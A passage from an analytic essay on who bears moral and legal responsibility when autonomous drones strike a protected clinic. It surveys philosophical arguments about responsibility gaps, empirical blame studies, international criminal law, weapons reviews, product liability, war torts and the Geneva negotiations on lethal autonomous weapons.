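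The argument therefore depends on a weapon being autonomous enough to excuse its commander but not autonomous enough to take the blame. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes real decisions without fully understanding their moral weight. Yet people do blame the adults who send children into battle, even if those adults don't control each shot. Sparrow could welcome this point, since he thinks nobody should send children or such machines into battle. But it also shows that someone can be responsible for sending out an agent they don't control.

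Few people want to blame the machine. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, Israel told other states in 2018 that humans always decide and that autonomous weapons "are decided upon". Sparrow argues that a machine can't be held responsible because it can't be punished. Punishing something means making it suffer in a way we would regret if it turned out to be innocent, and nobody can do that to a drone. If a machine could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for sending machines.

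### Does every death need a culprit?

Sparrow defends the sixth step by appealing to respect. He argues that if nobody takes responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, their killers treat them like vermin. He adds that the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

But he allows that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so his argument depends on how often that happens. If the 20 drones destroy the military radars they were sent to destroy, the commander is plainly responsible for the deaths of the crews. Deaths could be nobody's responsibility only when a drone does something the commander didn't want, so the objection wouldn't apply to a weapon that rarely does so.

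Responsibility gaps can arise with human soldiers too. A pilot given bad intelligence may bomb a clinic by honest mistake, and the analyst who supplied it may also have a good excuse. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that we already understand the morality of war well enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption, shared by pessimists and optimists about AI, that technology creates such a gap.

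They are right that excusable mistakes are nothing new, but the comparison with soldiers leaves one difference unexplained. A soldier who shoots prisoners against orders is guilty even if the commander is innocent. When a drone does the same thing, either someone else bears the soldier's share of the responsibility or no one does.

### Responsibility for taking the risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replies that the commander controls something even after the link fails. He imagines a killer who has two captives and switches on a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer is obviously responsible for switching it on, despite not controlling which captive dies. Similarly, the commander controlled whether the village would face drones that might hit a clinic, even without controlling whether one would hit this clinic.

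Matthias rejected a statistical answer. He wrote that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't help to assign responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. But people can be responsible for imposing a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. Drunk drivers, for example, are responsible for the danger they create even though they don't know which pedestrian they will hit.

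This is the strongest reply to the gap argument, but it doesn't always identify someone to blame. The random killer wants a death, and the commander may not. Himmelreich gives a closer comparison. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but may deserve no blame. If releasing the drones was a reasonable risk, the commander owes the families an explanation, but they may have nobody to blame. If the drone's records burned with it, the commander also can't tell them why it chose that radar.

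Miller similarly argues that, under some restricted conditions, even the unpredictability of self-learning weapons needn't make their use wrong. It is hard to decide how much risk is reasonable, and for whom. The commander's pilots benefit from the attack on the radars, while the patients bear much of the risk.

### One strike or the whole launch

Whether someone could have foreseen the deaths depends on how one describes what they did. Suppose each drone has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a protected building during the mission, and that one drone's mistake doesn't affect the chance of another's. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is:

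1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent

A minister who approves 100 such missions should expect about 20 such strikes, because 100 × 20 × 0.01 = 20.

The claim that "nobody could have expected this" is fairly plausible for one drone and one clinic, much less plausible for the launch, and absurd for the programme of 100 missions. An investigator who examines only the strike will tend to find an accident, while one who examines the programme will find a policy with predictable harm. They can agree on every fact, so their disagreement comes from how they describe what happened. Both descriptions are accurate, but people can't escape responsibility for a policy by describing its results one at a time.

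Responsibility depends on what people know, because that affects what they can foresee. The developer may know the 1 per cent figure while the commander has only a sales brochure. A nurse could have told either of them where the clinic was. Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have been expected to find out. The table shows how the verdict on the same explosion changes with what people knew.

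| What happened before the launch | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|
| The commander knew about the clinic and didn't bother to exclude it from the search area | The commander |
| Tests showed that the drones ignore protected sites near strong radar signals, and the developer hid this | The developer |
| The army never asked for test results and told the commander that the drones were reliable | The army and the officials who bought the drones; the commander too, if the claim was obviously doubtful |
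| The clinic opened that morning, after everyone had checked the area with care | Probably nobody |

The first three rows contain no gap, although finding the right person could take years. Zeskind, writing for the Lieber Institute, expects it to be very hard to work out who, if anyone, should answer for a learning system's decisions. This is a problem of evidence, and failing to identify a responsible person doesn't show that nobody was responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would reduce the problem by requiring at least one person to understand the system before anyone uses it.

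The last row does contain a gap in blame, but a shell fired with the same care could have left the same gap. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps are sometimes welcome. This is easier to accept when every available choice was terrible and blame would only add to the suffering, and harder if an army can create gaps on purpose, for instance by keeping test results from its commanders.

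Whether observers see a gap in responsibility also depends on what they want from a finding of responsibility. The families may want an explanation and an apology. Other villagers may care most about preventing the next strike, and the commander wants not to be punished for somebody else's mistake. A public inquiry could satisfy the families without finding anyone to punish, so people who disagree about whether there is a gap should first say what they think is missing.

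### Armies and states

An army may have done something very wrong even when no individual in it did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. An army that buys drones meets these conditions because it can demand test results, read them and cancel the purchase.

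The wider network of people behind the drones probably doesn't meet the conditions for being responsible as a group. The chip makers, the programmers, the people who labelled the training images and the officers who planned the attack may never have met, and they didn't form a joint judgement about attacking clinics. Luciano Floridi has proposed holding everyone in such a network responsible even if nobody was at fault. He aims to make them all more careful, not to punish them.

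Collective responsibility explains why a state should apologise, compensate the families and withdraw the drones, but not what any particular official should have done differently. Blaming the army as a whole may also let everyone in it escape blame. An inquiry can blame the army and still investigate who decided not to request the test results.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another solution is for someone to accept responsibility before the launch. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. In Taddeo and Blanchard's version, the "moral gambit", the people who design, develop and deploy a weapon would accept responsibility for all its effects, including those they can't foresee. They would have to do so voluntarily and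 with full information, not simply as part of the job.

Requiring someone to accept responsibility for the drones before launch would be useful, because if no informed person were willing to do so, that would be a good reason not to launch them. But accepting responsibility doesn't give anyone more control or foresight. A mayor who accepts responsibility for next year's weather doesn't become blameworthy for a flood. Signing doesn't change what the commander can be blamed for, which is the decision to launch.

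The promise must also carry consequences. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, two other adults and seven children. The Pentagon called the strike a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If officers who lose the gambit can expect the same treatment, they risk little by accepting it. But very severe penalties could make officers refuse weapons that would have been safer for civilians than the alternatives.

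Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones a person gambles with other people's lives. They classify weapons by purpose, so one meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it might unexpectedly kill someone. The 20 drones are hard to classify because their commander can say that the target is a radar, but a crew operates it. Taddeo and Blanchard also require users to reduce the risk of unintended deaths as far as possible, and sending explosives at radars with crews beside them hardly meets that requirement. Their restriction should therefore rule out the gambit here, but an army could exploit the wording by insisting that the drones are meant to destroy only equipment.

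### The operator as crumple zone

Proponents of the gap argument worry that nobody will take the blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they could barely influence, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

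One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and a related tank stayed full, so the operators concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had long ignored problems with the plant's filters, one of which had clogged and set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

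Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that focusing on those mistakes hides the role of the people who designed the control room, neglected the maintenance or failed to enforce standards.

The drone operator whose screen went blank in the fifth minute is unlikely to be made a scapegoat, because everyone can see that they had no control. The risk of being blamed unfairly is greater if the link holds. The operator then has two seconds for each request, approves the dive at the radar beside the clinic, and leaves a record of the approval. Their formal authority makes them easy to blame, although they had no time to find out about the clinic. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand was in a similar position, if Hawley is right that this was unfair.

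Operators are sometimes to blame. If the screen showed the clinic and the operator had a minute to look at it, approving the attack could be reckless. Investigators should ask what a careful person in the same seat could have done with the same time and information. If that person could have done almost nothing, they should look at whoever decided that one operator could supervise 20 drones.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees the most pressing danger in commanders who use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility. This fits Elish's concern, because if a commander says "the machine chose", investigators may turn to the operator, whose name is on the approval. Insisting that somebody must always be responsible could make this worse unless people also insist on finding the right person.

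### How people actually assign blame

Experiments on AI outside war show that many people don't share the philosophers' reluctance to blame machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked participants to explain their judgements about harm that involved an AI system. The researchers classed 417 explanations as accepting that a machine can be to blame, and the participants who gave them blamed the AI about as much as its designer and its user. A smaller group rejected the idea and gave the AI almost no blame.

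Participants who stressed the machine's role blamed developers more, and those who refused to blame machines tended to blame developers less. People don't seem to divide a fixed amount of blame among the suspects. If people reacted to drones in the same way, the commander couldn't count on saying "the drone chose it" to reduce public anger at the humans involved.

Evidence is mixed on whether people blame the human or the machine more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested. In another experiment, people assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. In a further experiment,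 people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

The result from Awad and colleagues fits the idea that human operators act as moral crumple zones, but driving is a poor guide to war because car passengers usually want the same thing as the driver, and cars are not designed to kill. Researchers could test the idea more directly by describing the clinic strike to two groups and varying only whether the operator had two seconds or a minute to decide. If both groups blamed the operator equally, people would be responding to the operator's formal authority and ignoring how little time the operator had to use it.

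## Who answers in law, and whose knowledge the law counts

Philosophers can leave open who deserves blame for the three patients killed at the clinic, but a court needs a defendant, and the drone can't be one. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the expert group at the Geneva arms talks, the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". That leaves the state, the commander, the commander's superiors and the developer. Each is subject to different rules, which also differ in whose knowledge matters.

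### The state

Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. Although a drone isn't a member of the armed forces, the commander who releases it is, so lawyers can attribute its strike to the state without deciding how autonomous the drone was or proving that any individual had a guilty mind.

The families must still prove that the strike broke a rule. If the clinic opened that morning, after everyone had carefully checked the area, the state may have broken none, in which case it would owe them nothing. If the army bought the drones without asking for test results, the state will find it much harder to argue that it took feasible precautions, whatever the commander believed.

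The families will also struggle to find a court to hear their case. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for what their forces do in war, and only governments can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. Iran sued the United States there after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but didn't accept legal liability.

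### The commander on trial

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a mental element, meaning what the accused intended or knew. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. If the charge is an attack with excessive civilian harm, the accused must have launched it knowing the harm would be clearly excessive.

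This is difficult to prove when a weapon's behaviour is probabilistic. With the 1 per cent risk per drone assumed earlier, the 20 drones have an 18 per cent chance of hitting at least one protected building. A commander who knows this takes a serious risk, but does not know that the drones will hit a clinic. Over 23 such missions, the chance rises above 99 per cent. A minister who approves 100 missions therefore knows that protected buildings will be hit, but not in which attack, and a prosecutor has to prove the crime for a particular attack.

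A commander's guilt could depend on whether the court accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as a sufficient mental state. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Its judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not merely negligently. The ICC's judges have generally read their statute as excluding recklessness. Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) examines this problem in relation to the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians.

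Supporters of accepting recklessness as enough for a conviction argue that a commander shouldn't escape punishment by using a weapon that makes harm probable rather than certain. Opponents reply that almost every attack near civilians involves some risk, and that officers who could go to prison for misjudging it might avoid new weapons that would have killed fewer people. That concern matters little when the commander had the test results, knew about the clinic and could have excluded it from the search area in a minute.

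A developer who hid the test results would be even harder to convict. Under the ICC's rules on aiding a crime, the helper must act for the purpose of facilitating it, and a company that hides a defect usually does so to sell its product.

### A drone is not a subordinate

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they didn't order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine looks promising for holding commanders responsible for autonomous weapons because "should have known" is easier to prove than intent.

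Command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime. A drone can't commit one because it can't have the mental element a crime requires, and the commander can't punish it afterwards. The doctrine still applies to the people around the drone. Suppose a general learns that one of his officers keeps releasing drones over villages without checking for clinics. If the officer's conduct is criminal and the general does nothing, the general may be guilty too.

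*Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014) uses "command responsibility" more broadly. Trsek, a US Air Force officer, defines risk as the probability of misidentifying a target multiplied by the consequences. Commanders could program a weapon to fire only when its confidence in a target passes a set threshold. If they lower the threshold so that the weapon fires more often, responsibility for the extra mistakes moves up to them. He thinks it absurd to hold a fighter pilot liable for misidentifying an aircraft too far away to see, when the pilot must rely on electronic information alone.

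This is a sensible way to find the person who made the decision, but it doesn't make that decision a crime. Trsek also goes too far when he argues that identifying targets perfectly would make command responsibility useless. A drone that identified everything perfectly could still kill a surrendering crew if its commander wanted them dead.

### Four practical obstacles

In 2022 the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin. Burak Oktenli's essay for the Lieber Institute takes four obstacles to accountability from it. States haven't settled how the law applies to these weapons. Unpredictable software makes old disputes about responsibility worse. So many people contribute, from programmers to commanders, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.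 And when commanders commit to using a weapon, they may be unable to foresee what it will do.

Oktenli regards only the last as partly an engineering problem, and the others as governance problems. But more predictable software would clearly help with the second too.

The third obstacle predates autonomous weapons. In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Trsek lists the official report's findings. Nobody had clear procedures for including helicopters in the day's flights. The officer in charge of the radar plane's crew was not properly qualified, and his crew knew about the helicopters but didn't tell the fighter pilots. The helicopters' identification equipment had the wrong settings, and the pilots mistook the helicopters for Soviet-made Hinds. Only one officer, from the radar plane, faced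 a court martial, and he was acquitted.

This was friendly fire, not an attack on civilians, and humans made every decision. With an autonomous weapon, programmers, testers and data suppliers also contribute. DiNapoli observes that people who focus on the human in the loop tend to overlook those involved earlier.

### The view from the commander's chair

Legal judgment of an attack depends mostly on what the commander could reasonably have concluded before the launch. What the nurse knew about the clinic's location, what the developer knew about the failure rate, and what an investigator will eventually learn about both mostly don't count.

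The usual precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in the winter of 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he forced the inhabitants out and had their houses destroyed to deny the troops shelter. The pursuit didn't come. In 1948 an American tribunal in Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, although it convicted him on others. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might not have been necessary, but found that he could honestly have thought it was, given how the situation looked to him.

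The more demanding test in the Galić judgment is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander's honest belief in a sales brochure might satisfy a court that considered only honesty, but a court applying the Galić test would ask whether a reasonably well-informed officer would have believed the brochure.

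Delegates in Geneva relied on the same idea in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and doesn't require perfect prediction. Canada's delegate was open to requiring only that people can "reasonably" anticipate the effects.

The standard makes the judgment depend much less on information, because everyone in the courtroom has to judge from the same position. Someone still has to decide what information was available, though. A failure rate that the developer would have emailed on request is hard to call unavailable. The rule of precautions supports this view, since it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. But a fair court wouldn't blame the commander for not knowing a developer's secret that no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered.

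### Can a commander rely on test results?

A drone can still be lawful to use even if nobody can explain why its neural network classified an antenna as a military radar. Soldiers have long fired shells without understanding how the fuses work, because tests had shown how often they fail. Similarly, a commander may know how often a drone makes mistakes, and in which conditions, even if they can't know why.

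Test results can mislead, however, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the developer reports 300 test flights in which no drone hit a protected building. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 per cent

The clean record is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but much weaker evidence that it is below half a per cent. To have the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 flights without a failure. Few commanders would work this out themselves, but an army can employ someone to do it.

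The tests must also resemble the mission. Three thousand flights over a desert provide almost no evidence of how a drone behaves beside a clinic, and tests of last year's software may not apply to this year's. A commander may reasonably rely on tests that covered similar places, targets and software. A commander who knows that the tests didn't cover these should restrict the drones to conditions that the tests did cover, or not release them.

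If the army told the commander that the drones were reliable without having tested them, a criminal charge against the commander would probably fail, because the commander may have acted reasonably on what the army said. The state can't use the same excuse so easily, because its own officials chose not to find out whether the drones were reliable.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. These reviews matter more for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because much of what a soldier would decide in battle must be decided during design.

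Oktenli argues that choosing a swarm's composition rule, which combines the drones' readings into one decision, is a legal decision as well as an engineering one. Reviewers should be able to identify where human judgement enters in each mode of operation, because a commander can't find that judgement afterwards if the design never required it.

The earlier calculation for five drones with independent errors supports him. An engineer could make the group almost 200 times as likely to attack a civilian object by letting any one drone's reading start an attack, instead of requiring three to agree. The drones' cameras and classifiers would stay the same, so a lawyer who reviewed only the individual drones would miss the increased risk.

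A changed setting may therefore need a new review. In Geneva, Pakistan's delegate said that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia's delegate called a separate clause on modifications superfluous because ordinary reviews already cover them. Britain's delegate objected that the draft asked whether the modification complied with the law, rather than whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September. After these and other objections, the chair set the clause aside for further work.

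Turkey, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, objected to the draft's use of wording from it. Even states that have joined carry out their own reviews and usually keep them secret. A review also can't approve every later attack. Reviewers may find that the drones can be used lawfully in a desert, and a commander may then release them over a village.

### What a log can establish

An investigator will start with the drone's log. According to Oktenli, a good log would record when the sensors agreed and disagreed, what led to each classification, the probability the system assigned to it, when each step took place, and whether the classification changed back and forth before settling.

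The last item could be legally important because the law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Suppose a drone's log shows that it classified a man as a soldier, then as a civilian, then as a soldier again within two seconds, and then attacked. This would be strong evidence that the drone should not have attacked. But it wouldn't show that any human had doubts, because nobody saw the readings, and a court can't treat data in a drone's memory as something its commander knew.

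Mission logs can change what later commanders ought to know. If logs from ten missions show drones repeatedly mistaking weather radars for military ones, the officer who launches the next mission would struggle to argue that such a mistake was unforeseeable. Good logs therefore make it harder for officers to plead ignorance, which gives an army a reason not to keep or read them.

Even if no enemy has fed the drone false information, a court can't tell from the drone's log whether the expected military advantage justified the expected harm. The court needs the commander's orders, the intelligence reports, the test results and evidence from the ground.

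### Suing the developer

Outside war, people injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving a crime. American law makes this much harder for military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued after his son drowned in a crash. He argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards and the water pressure held it shut. The court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers the contractor knew about but the government didn't.

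The third condition matters most for the drones, and it covers only dangers the developer knew about. A developer who hid tests showing that the drones ignore protected sites near strong radar signals would lose the protection, but one who never ran the tests might keep it. The rule therefore discourages developers from hiding what they know but gives them little reason to learn more. An army can correct this by requiring particular tests in the contract.

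Foreign victims face a further obstacle. Families of those killed on the Iranian airliner sued the American government and companies involved in building the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, relying on an exception for the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime. If other courts follow that reasoning, the patients' families could lose even if they proved that the drones were defective.

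### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof instead proposes using tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation without anyone being convicted of a crime. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that these weapons could cause serious violations of the law of war even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for the harm. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

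International law already makes states pay for some damage without proof of fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for any damage the object causes on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million.

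War torts would help most when nobody did anything wrong, as when a drone strikes a clinic that opened that morning. To hold the state liable, the victims' families would have to show only that its drone caused the harm. They wouldn't need to examine the software or identify anyone at fault. Liability would also give armies a financial reason to buy safer drones.

Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the state must pay. Suppose it pays $100,000 for each death, and each strike on a protected building kills three people. The 20 drones cause an average of 0.2 such strikes per mission, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 3 × $100,000 = $60,000, or $3,000 per drone. An army might accept this as a small addition to the mission's cost. Compensation therefore can't replace criminal law for commanders who ignore known risks.

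The larger difficulty is getting states to agree, since those that expect to use many autonomous weapons would pay the most. A state could also deny that the drone was its own, and the wreckage may not be enough to prove whose it was if both sides fly similar models.

### The accountability clauses

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS had five provisions on accountability. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. States must ensure that individuals are accountable, partly through a responsible human chain of command. They should provide understandable controls, instructions and training. They must take steps to prevent and suppress violations. They must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve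 violations.

The first provision caused little trouble, since states had accepted the principle in 2019, but Russia's delegate wanted the last one deleted, calling it interference in internal affairs. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate replied that the word "internal" leaves the form of the investigation to each state, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. In his revision of 3 September, the chair cut the paragraph to what he called "the essence" to avoid dictating to states, according to a United Nations transcript.

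The group adopted its report on 4 September, and the chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that it includes measures on responsibility and accountability (UN transcript). Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has, and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data (UN transcript). On that reading, the report would not help a court obtain the code or data it needed to learn why a drone had targeted the clinic.

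The group had also removed the reference to traceability. Pakistan had argued that individual accountability and effective investigation are impossible without traceability and explainability. That is right for cases that depend on what the drone detected, but too strong for cases where a commander's orders are damning enough. The report calls for states to hold people to account, but not for them to build weapons whose behaviour an investigator can reconstruct.

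### Is there a gap in the law?

Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reports that Russia and the United States, among others, think existing law is enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes that the United States helped draft the 2019 principles, under which the law of war applies in full and humans can't delegate responsibility for complying with it to machines. Oktenli agrees that the law doesn't need rewriting, but wants states to apply it earlier, when engineers choose how a swarm will make decisions.

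In *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Panama's delegate similarly said in Geneva that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. But states can be responsible for weapons they failed to control, so this argument is stronger for individuals than for states.

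The table shows how the legal routes apply to the clinic strike in each of the four versions of events from the discussion of moral blame. It assumes that families can prove what happened and find a court willing to hear them.

| What happened before the launch | State responsibility | War crime by the commander | Claim against the developer | War torts, on Crootof's 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
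| The commander knew about the clinic and didn't exclude it | Yes | Possible if recklessness is enough | Weak | State pays |
| The developer hid bad test results | Depends on whether the army should have found out | Unlikely | Strong, unless a combat exception blocks it | State pays |
| The army never asked for test results | Probably | Unlikely | Weak if the drones met their specification | State pays |
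| The clinic opened that morning, after careful checks | Probably not | No | No | State pays |

Supporters of existing law can point to the first three rows, which each have at least one possible defendant. Critics can point to the war crimes column, where a conviction is possible in only one row and depends on how an unsettled dispute is resolved. Both are describing the same law, but a diplomat who says there is no gap usually means that rules apply to every strike, while a family that says there is one may mean that nobody went to prison or paid them anything.

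The law has never punished careful attackers for honest mistakes, so the gap in the last row existed before autonomous weapons. The third row is the more serious problem. Officials who failed to ask for test results may have done more than anyone else to cause the deaths, but they launched no attack and commanded nobody who committed a crime. The state can be responsible for their failure, but international criminal law barely covers them. A national law that made it an offence to field such a weapon without adequate tests would cover them, and it wouldn't need the agreement of 128 states in Geneva.
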